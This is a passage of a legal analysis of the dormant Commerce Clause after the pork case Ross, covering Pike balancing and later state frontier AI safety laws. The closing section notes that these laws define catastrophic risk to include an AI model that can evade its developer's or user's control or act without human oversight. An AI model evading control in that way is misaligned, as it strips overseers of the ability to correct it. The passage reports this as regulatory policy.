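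The Court had already begun to read these cases narrowly. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Walsh* (2003), it upheld a Maine programme that pressed drug companies to pay rebates. It reasoned that Maine was neither regulating the price of any sale outside the state nor tying its own prices to prices elsewhere.

Roberts would still have counted effects in other states as part of the burden under the Pike test. Gorsuch objected that this was no different from the rule they had both rejected. Roberts answered that ordinary cross-border effects would not be enough. He had in mind a law so broad in its effect that even producers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply.

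Other parts of the Constitution may still limit what a state can do beyond its borders. According to the Paul, Weiss law firm memo *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause*, Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, suggested three: the Import-Export Clause, which restricts state taxes on imports; the Privileges and Immunities Clause, which protects visitors from other states against discrimination; and the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires states to respect one another's laws and judgments.

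Companies have also argued that a state law is invalid if it subjects them to inconsistent regulation. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh doubt that inconsistency is still a separate test. In *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023), they point out that the majority described the doctrine without mentioning such a test, and that firms operating in several states routinely comply with different rules. On their reading, a company can still complain about conflicting rules, but it must show that the conflict creates an undue burden under Pike.

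### How the nine justices divided

The justices split into four groups on the Pike claim. The Court's official summary of *Ross* lists who joined each part of the opinions, and Denning uses the separate opinions to work out which justices still accept balancing.

| Justices | Can courts compare these benefits and costs? | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Does Pike balancing survive for even-handed laws? | Vote on the dismissal |
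|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Mainly as a way to detect protectionism | Uphold |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Yes, if the benefits and burdens are comparable | Uphold |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Yes | Uphold |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |
| **Count** | **6–3 yes** | **5–4 yes** | **7–2 yes, including Barrett** | **5–4 uphold** |

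For their Pike claim to proceed, the producers needed five justices to agree both that their complaint alleged a substantial burden and that a court could weigh that burden against the law's benefits. Six justices thought courts could do the weighing, and five thought the complaint alleged a substantial burden, but only the four dissenters thought both. The other two votes for weighing came from Sotomayor and Kagan, who thought the complaint did not allege a substantial burden. The fifth vote on the burden came from Barrett, who thought courts could not weigh it against the benefits.

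If the justices had voted on each question separately and then combined the answers, the producers could have continued their lawsuit. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. It can arise whenever judges vote on the outcome of a case that depends on several questions.

Even if the case had continued, the producers could still have lost. The dissenters would only have told the Ninth Circuit to decide whether the producers had stated a valid claim, though Courthouse News reported that the dissenters thought California's law should have been struck down. If the Ninth Circuit had found the claim valid, the producers might still have had to prove their figures at trial and show that the burden was clearly excessive.

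Gorsuch did have a five-justice majority for a more general description of the Pike test. The majority said that the test is closely tied to the rule against discrimination, and that judges should use "extreme caution" before striking down an even-handed law. They read the Arizona melon case as one where the state's order revealed a discriminatory purpose. They also noted that the Court had never used Pike to stop a state from regulating the sale of an ordinary consumer good on equal terms within its own borders.

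The majority treated the cases on trucks and trains separately because those laws obstructed the means of transport themselves. Gorsuch distinguished the pork law from them, writing that pigs are not trucks or trains. Roberts replied that the Court had also used Pike against even-handed laws unrelated to transport. Sotomayor thought claims against such laws were further from the core of the test, but she did not rule them out.

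### What counts as a burden on commerce

Gorsuch, writing for the four justices who found no substantial burden, relied on *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had banned oil producers from running petrol stations in the state. Exxon argued that this would change the market's structure and might drive some companies out. The Court upheld the law, holding that the Commerce Clause does not protect a particular way of organising a business.

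Gorsuch thought pig farmers had at least as much choice as the oil companies. They could give all their pigs the required space, keep their California pork separate, or stop selling there. Farmers in other states who already met the standard might then replace those who left, in which case the law would only have moved sales from one group of out-of-state farmers to another.

In *Ross*, Gorsuch wrote that a substantial harm to interstate commerce remained "nothing more than a speculative possibility", whereas judges in the truck cases had called the safety benefits speculative. He also gave no weight to Californians possibly paying more for pork, because the doctrine does not address higher prices for a state's own consumers.

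Roberts thought the producers had alleged harms beyond the cost of complying. A packer cuts up a hog and sells the parts in several states, so a farmer may have to meet California's standard for the whole animal even if most of the meat goes elsewhere. California buys 13 percent of the country's pork, but its standard could therefore affect a much larger share of the country's hogs. The complaint alleged that all or most hog farmers would have to comply in practice, including farmers in Indiana and North Carolina who did not sell to California. It also alleged that the change would worsen the health of the national pig population.

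Roberts seems to have had the better argument at this stage of the case. If a judge must accept the allegation that farmers who avoid California will still have to comply, then they can't escape the requirements by leaving the California market, which was Gorsuch's third option. That allegation might well have failed at trial. Packers could trace compliant pigs without requiring changes from other farmers, and sales records would eventually show whether they did. Gorsuch's comparison with *Exxon* would be much stronger if those records showed that most farmers outside the California trade had changed nothing.

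Sotomayor called a substantial burden on interstate commerce a "threshold requirement". If the challenger fails to allege one, the state can win without defending its evidence. This part of the decision may matter most in practice for a state whose law has a doubtful safety benefit.

### Which reasons bind other courts?

Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's holding, but *Ross* gives two competing explanations of why the Pike claim failed. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no explanation has a majority, the holding is the position of the justices who supported the result on the narrowest grounds.

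Goldsmith and Volokh think it is easy to see that the opinion of the four justices who found no substantial burden controls, because it is narrower. Those four only applied the Pike test to one complaint, and they left open the possibility that the producers could file a better one. Three other justices questioned whether judges can do this kind of balancing at all, which would undermine much of the test.

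The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Did Justice Gorsuch Lose A Majority In National Pork Producers?*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, argues instead that no single opinion controls. The argument has some merit, because neither explanation for the result is a narrower version of the other. Barrett supplied the fifth vote for the result but expressly rejected the view that the burden was insufficient. That view can't be the narrowest ground if all five justices in the majority have to accept it. Goldsmith and Volokh's reading is still more practical, since it leaves most of the older law in place and most of the justices wanted to keep that law.

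Gorsuch could consistently hold both that judges cannot do the weighing and that the producers failed its first step, because a judge can say that a claim would fail even under a test the judge distrusts. The post also describes a tension between these positions, but challengers face the greater difficulty, because they have to answer both objections to win over a majority.

The vote count on balancing depends on who sits on the Court. Alito and Thomas, its two oldest members, were still justices in September 2026, according to Portside's *One of the Best Supreme Court Decisions in Years Is Still Alarming* (2026). *Ross* appears to remain the Court's latest full treatment of Pike balancing. In September 2026, Jensen, Chemerinsky and DeVeaux's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Court to decide whether the ban on discrimination applies to cannabis licences. A ruling on that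 might not affect any of the votes on balancing.

### Can judges weigh unlike things?

Justice Antonin Scalia made the best-known criticism of balancing in *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises* (1988), a case about time limits for suing out-of-state companies. He wrote that balancing was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Gorsuch quoted the line in *Ross*, where the producers' costs were in dollars and California's benefits were moral satisfaction and possibly better health. Philosophers and lawyers call such things incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale.

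Two things can sometimes be compared without a common scale. Most people would agree that a town should not spend its entire budget on one flower bed, even though nobody can put a dollar value on the flowers' beauty. A judge who applies the Pike test properly only needs to identify extreme cases and can leave the close ones to the state.

Gorsuch's better argument was that judges should not decide how much Californians' moral objection to confining pigs is worth. He thought no neutral legal rule could tell them. A judge who assigned it a value would be making a political choice, and voters cannot remove a federal judge who chooses badly. Barrett likewise thought that weighing that objection against money would mean second-guessing voters' moral judgments.

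Sotomayor and Kagan answered that courts can generally weigh unlike benefits and burdens, and that other areas of law already require it. For example, judges compare privacy with public safety when they decide whether a police search was reasonable. Roberts also thought courts could do this. He admitted that judges might misuse Pike to weigh whatever they liked, but he thought the test still protected free trade in a national market.

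Their answer is convincing on whether judges can make such comparisons, but less so on whether they should, because judges may be making them badly in those other areas too. Leaving the question to California's voters is also flawed, since most of the farmers who bear the cost could not vote there.

Gorsuch's solution was for pork producers to seek help from Congress, where pork-producing states have representatives. The industry has done so. In written testimony for the producers to the House Agriculture Committee, Hord (2025) warned that without action by Congress, they would face a costly patchwork of state rules. Manne and colleagues also read *Ross* as shifting such disputes from judges to Congress and the president. But if Congress does not act, that alone does not show whether it finds a state law acceptable or is busy or deadlocked.

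Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett would also limit which harms a challenger can cite against a law. The producers argued that California's rules could make pigs elsewhere less healthy. The three justices replied that the producers had not presented this as a separate legal harm, and that judges have no "roving license" to reconsider a state law in light of any out-of-state interest. The judge in Iowa's truck case had counted crashes that Iowa shifted to neighbouring states. The three justices did not discuss that kind of case, so it is unclear whether they would count deaths in other states.

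### Is safety easier to weigh than morality?

Safety benefits can be measured in deaths and illnesses prevented, and federal agencies routinely put a dollar value on the lives they expect a regulation to save. If a rule costs an industry $300 million a year and prevents 100 deaths a year, it costs $3 million per death prevented, and a judge could compare that figure with what agencies usually accept. No similar calculation exists for the wish not to take part in cruelty.

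Judges can resolve some safety disputes without deciding how much a life is worth. If a precaution causes more deaths than it prevents, a judge can compare the two numbers. If it does nothing for safety, any substantial burden on commerce is excessive, however much one values safety. Scalia's objection has little force in these cases because the judge only has to decide what the law does.

Even with a common unit, a judge can't estimate the benefit if the rule in the example might prevent 100 deaths or none and nobody can say how likely either is. The outcome will then probably depend on whether the state has to prove the benefit or the challenger has to disprove it.

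A safety law can be easier to attack than a moral one, because a law that rests only on safety can fail completely if its factual premise is wrong. The pork producers had conceded that a state may ban the sale of goods it considers immoral, wherever they come from. California achieved much of its moral aim simply by removing the banned pork from its shops, and no study of food poisoning could show that the ban had failed in this respect.

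This difference matters because of Barrett's vote. The four dissenters accepted the alleged burden and were willing to weigh it against the law's benefits. If the producers had brought the same complaint against a law with only a safety purpose, and Barrett had considered safety comparable with money, five justices would have voted to let the case continue.

It is uncertain whether she would. Her opinion described California's interest in moral terms and accepted balancing where the benefits and burdens are comparable. But she also joined the part of Gorsuch's opinion that listed health with morality among the things no court could weigh against the producers' costs. She might have meant that health can never be compared with money, or only that it could not be separated from the moral aim in this case. She did not have to choose in *Ross*, because California's law had both purposes and no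 court had heard any evidence about either.

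## Who has to prove the benefit, and how much proof do courts ask for?

A company that challenges an even-handed safety law under the Pike test has to prove its case in a set order, and courts consider the law's benefit last. In the main appeals since *Ross*, judges have ruled without deciding whether the law worked. Judges who do consider the benefit disagree about how much evidence a state needs. Some ask only whether lawmakers could reasonably have believed the law would help, while others examine the evidence presented at trial.

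### Burden first, benefit later

A lawsuit of this kind can go through three stages. In its complaint, the company must allege facts that plausibly show a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The pork producers' case ended at this stage. If the complaint survives, the two sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses. The judge may then grant summary judgment, a decision without a trial, if no remaining dispute about the facts could change the result. Only a company that gets past both stages can expect a trial like the one over Iowa's truck limit, where it can call its own experts to dispute the safety benefit.

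The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, described this order in *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Campbell* (2025), a case about a Massachusetts pork law. It quoted a Ninth Circuit gambling case, *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), which held that a challenger must show a "substantial" or "significant" burden before a court does any balancing. The Ninth Circuit had found support for this requirement in all the main opinions in *Ross*, though it admitted that no single passage on the point had five votes.

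A company needs hard evidence to survive summary judgment, as carmakers learned in the First Circuit's *Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers v. Gwadosky* (2005). Maine required carmakers to pay dealers the full retail rate for warranty repairs, and Ford recovered the cost by adding $500 to the wholesale price of each vehicle it sold there. Maine then banned such surcharges. The carmakers gave up any claim under the Pike test and argued that the ban discriminated against New Hampshire dealers and controlled prices in other states. But their main evidence about competition was an agreed statement that there was "some competition" between dealers in Maine and elsewhere. They had no figures on national prices or on customers crossing the border, and they lost without a trial. A company trying to prove a burden under Pike would need the same kind of figures.

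Because courts consider the burden on interstate commerce before the benefit, a state can win even if its law has no benefit. If judges weighed the two together from the start, a moderate burden might be enough to strike down a useless law. Considering the burden first is reasonable if the doctrine exists to protect interstate commerce, since a useless law that hardly affects other states is mainly a problem for the state's own voters. This order is harder to defend when the burden is real but difficult to measure, such as when the law is new.

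### When a reasonable belief is enough

In 1977 Minnesota banned the sale of milk in plastic jugs that customers could not return or refill, but still allowed paperboard cartons. The state wanted to save energy and reduce waste. Dairies and plastics companies sued. After long hearings, a state trial court called the evidence "in sharp conflict", sided with the companies and found that the ban would not achieve its goals.

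Minnesota's highest court also ruled for the companies. According to ELR's *Clover Leaf Creamery Co. v. State* (1979), a summary in an environmental law reporter, the judges found that plastic containers caused fewer waste problems than paper ones because plastic could be recycled, burned more easily, and made landfills more stable by not decomposing.

Justice Brennan rejected this way of judging the law in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co.* (1981). He wrote that the companies had to show that the facts behind the law "could not reasonably be conceived to be true" by lawmakers. They couldn't, because the legislature had relied on a reputable study of five kinds of milk container, which indicated that plastic jugs took more energy to make than cartons and more space in landfills. Minnesota's judges had reached the opposite conclusion on energy by changing some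 of the study's assumptions and believing the companies' expert. Brennan accepted that they might be right, but the question was "at least debatable", so he left it to the legislature.

The state's argument about future packaging was even less certain. It said the ban would give refillable bottles and plastic pouches more time, because dairies would be reluctant to switch again once they had invested in throwaway jugs. Minnesota's highest court had called this benefit "speculative and illusory" because it doubted the state would ever take the next step. Brennan accepted the argument anyway, saying it was enough that lawmakers could rationally have decided the ban *might* lead people to use better containers.

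Brennan wrote all of this about equal protection, a separate constitutional rule that requires a state to have a rational basis for treating one kind of product differently from another. When he turned to the Commerce Clause, he applied the Pike test and relied on the same benefits without asking again how well the state had proved them. But he also found that the burden was "relatively minor". Most dairies already used several kinds of packaging, and an Iowa dairy that joined the lawsuit sold 40 percent of its milk in packaging other than the banned jugs. Two of the three dairies that sued were from Minnesota, so they could complain to their own legislators.

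*Clover Leaf* is therefore good authority for upholding a law with a debatable benefit if the burden is minor, but much weaker authority if the burden is heavy. Justice Powell, who dissented in part, also noted that the two tests differ because a judge applying the Commerce Clause may reject a state's stated purpose as a pretext. The trial court had found that Minnesota's real aim was to help local dairies and pulpwood producers, and Powell wanted the state's highest court to consider that finding first. Two months later, in *Kassel*, he relied on a trial judge's findings to strike down Iowa's truck limit.

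Powell moved towards Brennan's position in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987). Indiana had made hostile takeovers harder by requiring other shareholders to agree before someone who bought a large block of shares could vote them. Critics thought this would discourage takeovers that were good for shareholders. Writing for the Supreme Court, Powell upheld the law, quoting Brennan's opinion in *Kassel* and declining to second-guess lawmakers about whether their law would be useful. But the law treated bidders from Indiana and elsewhere the same, so Powell again had no heavy burden on other states to weigh against the benefit.

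### A benefit that may never arrive

Some judges reach the same result by reading "putative" literally. In *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), the First Circuit considered a Maine law that required pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate drug prices for health plans, to tell those plans about discounts and conflicts of interest. The managers' trade association argued that these disclosures were unlikely to make drugs cheaper. The judges replied that only the putative benefits counted, and that it "matters not whether these benefits actually come into being".

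Taken literally, this would let a state defend a law that everyone knows does nothing. The judges in *Rowe* didn't have to go that far, because the association had shown so little burden on interstate commerce. Its only complaint on that point was that some firms would stop doing business in Maine, and the judges held that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms.

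A more sensible reading is that lawmakers can only predict a benefit, so a judge should ask whether the prediction was reasonable. A sea wall can have value before any flood comes, but if engineers show that it would collapse in the first storm, the state can no longer reasonably predict a benefit. This reading also fits the Supreme Court's truck decisions better. Wisconsin's length limit had a putative safety benefit too, and the Court struck it down after the trucking companies produced strong evidence that the benefit did not exist.

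*State Benefits Under the Pike Balancing Test of the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2024), a law review article, calls the standard for benefits unsettled and argues that the analysis of benefits determines the outcome of Pike cases. That may be true of the truck cases, but it does not describe the recent appeals well, because most of the challengers in those appeals lost on the question of burden.

### Should there be a trial at all?

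In 1992 Chicago banned the sale of spray paint and large permanent markers because vandals were using them for graffiti. Paint companies sued, and a federal judge struck down the ban after hearing six days of evidence. He concluded that it would not work because determined vandals would buy paint in the suburbs, while the 99 percent of customers who obeyed the law would lose a useful product.

In *National Paint & Coatings Association v. City of Chicago* (1995), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reversed a trial judge's ruling against Chicago's ban on spray paint. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted the city's argument that the trial judge should not have held a trial. The city did not argue that he had got the facts wrong. Two economists had testified that the ban would in effect raise the price of spray paint and reduce its use. Experts disagreed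 about how much, but Easterbrook thought a real dispute was enough for the city to win.

His reasoning depends on the difference between legislative facts, such as whether banning paint sales reduces graffiti, and the facts of a particular case, such as whether a shop sold a can of paint. In a case about Chicago's gun laws, the Northern District of Illinois, a federal trial court, quoted an appeals ruling that trials settle only the facts of the particular case. On this view, a judge may not hold a trial on legislative facts.

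Chicago's ban was also limited because the city could not regulate shops in the suburbs. Easterbrook answered that the trip to the suburbs and the risk of a fine still worked like a price increase, which might at least discourage teenagers from taking up graffiti. He added that people and goods cross borders so easily that almost every local law loses some of its effect. If that were enough to defeat a law, he reasoned, only national laws would survive. This is a good reason not to treat such a law as worthless, but a judge who has to weigh its benefit still needs some idea of how much is lost.

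Easterbrook held that the Pike test did not apply, so he did not have to weigh benefits against burdens. In his view, the test covers neutral laws that in practice burden out-of-state firms more than local ones, such as Iowa's truck limit. Chicago's spray-paint ban gave local firms no advantage. Someone who couldn't buy spray paint would probably buy a brush and a can of paint from the same manufacturers, most of them outside Illinois. He held that such a law needs only a rational basis, and he put Indiana's takeover law in the same group.

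For laws that do fall under Pike, Easterbrook described a standard between rational-basis review and a full trial. The state must show that "reasonable persons who held all states' interests in equal regard" could think the law does more good than harm. The state can be wrong about disputed facts, but it can't ignore harm to its neighbours. Iowa would have struggled to meet this standard, because its own transportation director agreed that its truck limit caused more accidents and deaths overall. The standard also puts some burden of proof on the state, whereas the First Circuit put the burden on the challenger in *Rowe*.

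Judge Ilana Rovner agreed that Chicago should win but disagreed that such trials are always improper. She wrote that once the Pike test applies, a trial judge may examine a law's actual benefits, regardless of what a reasonable lawmaker might have believed. She cited the Wisconsin and Iowa truck cases, in which the Supreme Court had reviewed evidence of actual benefits.

Rovner's reading of those cases is more convincing than a general ban on trials. The Wisconsin case supports her best, because all eight justices who took part voted against the state after trial evidence had discredited its safety claim. The Iowa case supports her less, because only four justices relied on the trial evidence. Easterbrook accepted that Pike may require some fact-finding, for example about which products customers would buy instead, but he and Rovner disagreed about whether a judge may go on to decide if the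 law works.

### Does a heavier burden call for more proof?

These decisions conflict less in their results than in what the judges wrote. The burden was small in the milk jug and pharmacy cases, and nobody had shown that the spray paint ban favoured local firms. In the Wisconsin and Iowa cases, the trucking companies had proved a heavy burden. Judges may look harder at a benefit when the burden is heavier.

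The wording of the Pike test gives this idea some support, since it makes the burden a court will tolerate depend on the local interest involved. But no majority of the Supreme Court has adopted the idea as a rule about evidence, and the 1968 decision upholding Arkansas's costly train crew laws fits poorly with it.

The choice of standard matters most when a state has some evidence and the challenger has better evidence. Minnesota won with one reputable study, even though a trial court had found the other side more persuasive. Under Rovner's approach, a company that had also proved a heavy burden on interstate commerce could have used the trial court's findings to win.

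When neither side has much evidence, for example because the feared harm has never happened, who has the burden of proof matters more than the standard. A company with that burden will probably lose under any of these standards, unless the judge treats the lack of evidence as a sign that the benefit is imaginary.

### The Supreme Court's doubts about its own ability

The Supreme Court has sometimes declined to weigh costs and benefits because it did not trust itself to predict them. In *General Motors Corp. v. Tracy* (1997), it upheld an Ohio tax exemption for natural gas bought from local utilities. General Motors, which bought its gas from independent sellers, had to pay the tax. Justice David Souter worried that a ruling for the company might harm households that depended on the utilities. He wrote that judges were poorly equipped to gather the facts needed to predict whether it would,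 and had no training in making such predictions.

Souter returned to the problem in *Department of Revenue v. Davis* (2008). Kentucky taxed the interest its residents earned on other states' bonds but not on its own, and a couple who owned out-of-state bonds sued. To decide their claim under the Pike test, the Court would have had to predict how ending the exemption would affect the bond market and small towns that borrow money. Souter thought courts were poorly suited to making such predictions and that Congress could do better.

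Both cases were about taxes, and both required predictions about how a whole market would react. Comparing accident rates for two kinds of truck is much easier, so these opinions don't show that judges can't assess safety evidence. They do make it harder for challengers to win, because a company usually needs an economic prediction to prove that a law burdens interstate commerce. In *Ross*, Justice Gorsuch repeated Souter's doubts, and the trial judge in the Massachusetts pork case then quoted them when he ruled against the farmers.

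### What courts have done since Ross

Less than four months after *Ross*, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, decided *Truesdell v. Friedlander* (2023). Phillip Truesdell's family ran a non-emergency ambulance company in Ohio, seven miles from a hospital in Maysville, Kentucky. Kentucky hospitals and nursing homes called almost every day to ask for its services. But Kentucky allowed new ambulance companies only if they could show a need for more ambulances, and it let existing companies object. Four local providers objected, and the state turned Truesdell down.

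Kentucky's legislature believed open competition would create too many health facilities and waste money. Truesdell's company thought the rule only protected existing businesses. The judges found the company's concerns valid but did not settle the dispute for trips within Kentucky. After both sides had gathered evidence, the company had mostly shown harm to Kentucky's own patients, not substantial harm to interstate commerce. The company's lawyers, in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Victory for Ohio family! Sixth Circuit rolls back certificate-of-need laws*, quoted the court as writing that the law "may well be folly", but that the legislature had inflicted these costs "on its own people".

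The company did win the right to carry patients from Kentucky to Ohio under *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not refuse a carrier a licence for interstate trips because existing carriers already meet the demand. Under that rule, the benefits of Kentucky's law were irrelevant, so the Sixth Circuit did not have to weigh them against the burden on interstate commerce. The judges thought it debatable whether later decisions had undermined *Buck*, but held that they had to follow it until the Supreme Court said otherwise.

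California's pork law survived another challenge in *Iowa Pork Producers Association v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in June 2024. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. The First Circuit relied on the Ninth Circuit's ruling when it held that federal meat inspection law did not preempt the similar law in Massachusetts.

Massachusetts voters passed their law in 2016, partly to reduce "the risk of foodborne illness". Farmers and a pork processor from other states sued. They never presented evidence on the Pike test, because they had asked the trial judge to rule only on discrimination. When the state then asked for judgment on both claims, the judge ruled for the state on the Pike claim, holding that *Ross* had settled the issue and made evidence unnecessary.

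The First Circuit agreed in October 2025. The farmers had argued that five justices in *Ross* supported their claim, counting Barrett with the four dissenters. The judges answered that Barrett had agreed with the dissenters only about the burden, and that the benefits of the Massachusetts law were no easier to weigh against that burden than those of California's. They did not examine whether the law prevented any food poisoning.

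This goes further than *Ross*, which upheld the dismissal of one complaint without ruling out that a better one could succeed. But the judges saw no meaningful difference between the two cases because the new allegations matched the old ones.

The available evidence didn't suggest a large burden either. According to a brief the judges cited, Tyson Foods conceded that California's law had not harmed its operations, and Seaboard Foods, which keeps 7.2 million hogs, reported higher sales after the law took effect. The brief came from Niman Ranch, a competitor that sells crate-free pork and benefits from such laws. Still, Tyson's admission is fairly strong evidence, because Tyson had little reason to play down the cost.

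In *Cookware Sustainability Alliance v. Kessler*, manufacturers brought a similar challenge to Minnesota's ban on cookware containing PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals. In February 2025, a federal trial judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continued, because he thought the manufacturers were unlikely to win.

Upside Foods, a California company that grows cultivated meat from animal cells, got further by alleging protectionism. Florida banned the sale of cultivated meat in 2024, and its officials had promoted the ban partly as a way to protect the state's ranchers. In April 2025 a federal judge rejected the company's argument that federal food law preempted the ban, but let it pursue its claim under the dormant Commerce Clause.

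No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have struck down a neutral safety law under the Pike test. The First Circuit repeated the Sixth Circuit's observation that the Supreme Court had not used the test to strike down a law in more than 30 years.

### What would a challenger need today?

A company's best option is still to raise an objection other than Pike. The Massachusetts farmers lost their Pike claim, but the trial judge removed an exemption for pork sold on the premises of federally inspected plants. The pork processor could have used the exemption only by opening a plant in Massachusetts, so the judge held that it discriminated against out-of-state businesses. Truesdell likewise won only where he could rely on a fixed rule.

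A company that has to rely on Pike would need to show harm to the interstate market itself. Lost profits, higher prices for the state's own residents and the departure of a few firms have not been enough. The company would have a better chance if it showed that the law obstructs transport between states, or that it forces changes on companies that don't sell in the state. It would also need data on prices, sales or routes, because the carmakers in Maine lost when they offered little more than assertions.

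The company would then have to challenge the law's benefit under whichever standard the court used. In the First Circuit, it would have to overcome the statement in *Rowe* that whether the benefits ever arrive does not matter. In the Seventh Circuit, it would first have to show that the law favours local firms in practice, or the court would apply the rational basis test. A court that followed Rovner would let it try to prove that the law does not work. Alternatively, the company could propose a rule that protects people equally well while burdening other states less. The milk jug companies tried this, but each of their proposals was either more burdensome than the ban or less likely to work.

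Appeals courts therefore disagree about when the Pike test applies and how real a benefit must be. The Seventh Circuit's view of when it applies seems hard to reconcile with *Ross*, where most of the justices were willing to use the test even for laws that don't favour local firms. This disagreement has had little effect on results, because recent challengers have rarely proved a substantial burden. It would matter much more if a company proved a heavy burden and the state's only defence was a disputed claim about safety.

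## What do state frontier AI laws require, and what evidence supports them?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models. Lawmakers were worried about catastrophes on a scale that AI does not appear to have caused yet. The laws require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They do not set a level of safety that a model must reach, and a developer that finds its model dangerous can still release it if its own plan allows that.

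### Three laws from one template

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, at first differed a good deal from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed and replaced the original provisions. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan conclude in *The new frontier* that it brought New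 York "neatly into alignment" with California. The final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Most of its wording comes from the other two laws, but it adds a yearly audit.

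All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish a basic report on it and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

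The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, gives in full. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

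- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lists a 100-person threshold and a $100 million minimum in computing costs for New York's law, but the amended statute has neither.

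### What developers have to do

A large developer's main duty is to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company chooses the thresholds and precautions, but once it publishes them it must follow them, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not.

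A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must normally send the state a summary of any risk assessments of its internal models every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

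| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
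| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In Illinois, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, may not make payment depend on the result, and must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes these audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards", so a company that promised little in its framework could pass easily.

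### What lawmakers said the laws would achieve

A state could claim that laws like these lead to fewer catastrophes, earlier warning of danger, and better information for writing later rules. California's legislature directly claimed the last two benefits but was much more cautious about the first.

The legislature wrote in its findings that "there is concern that" advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and it named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It cited a report on frontier AI policy and testimony from its own hearings. It wanted incident reports so that authorities would be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and it wanted to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research and alert policymakers". It expected that it might need to regulate smaller developers later.

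The legislature's only statement about prevention was that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". It said it intended to create more transparency, but did not predict how many accidents that would prevent.

New York's legislature repeated most of these findings but left out the list of dangers and the reference to the policy report. The Illinois law has no findings, but its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, made the strongest claim about prevention. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, she described the law as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

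Illinois could still present evidence if a company challenged its law, as Maine did when it proved the dangers of imported baitfish at a hearing more than 20 years after banning the fish. But California starts in a better position, because a legislature that records its evidence when it passes a law makes it harder for a challenger to argue that the safety purpose was an afterthought.

The benefits also differ in how easily a state could prove them. California can show that its law provides more information by pointing to the reports it receives. To show that the law prevents catastrophes, it would need evidence that a catastrophe is a realistic possibility and that the law makes one less likely.

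### The break-in at Hugging Face

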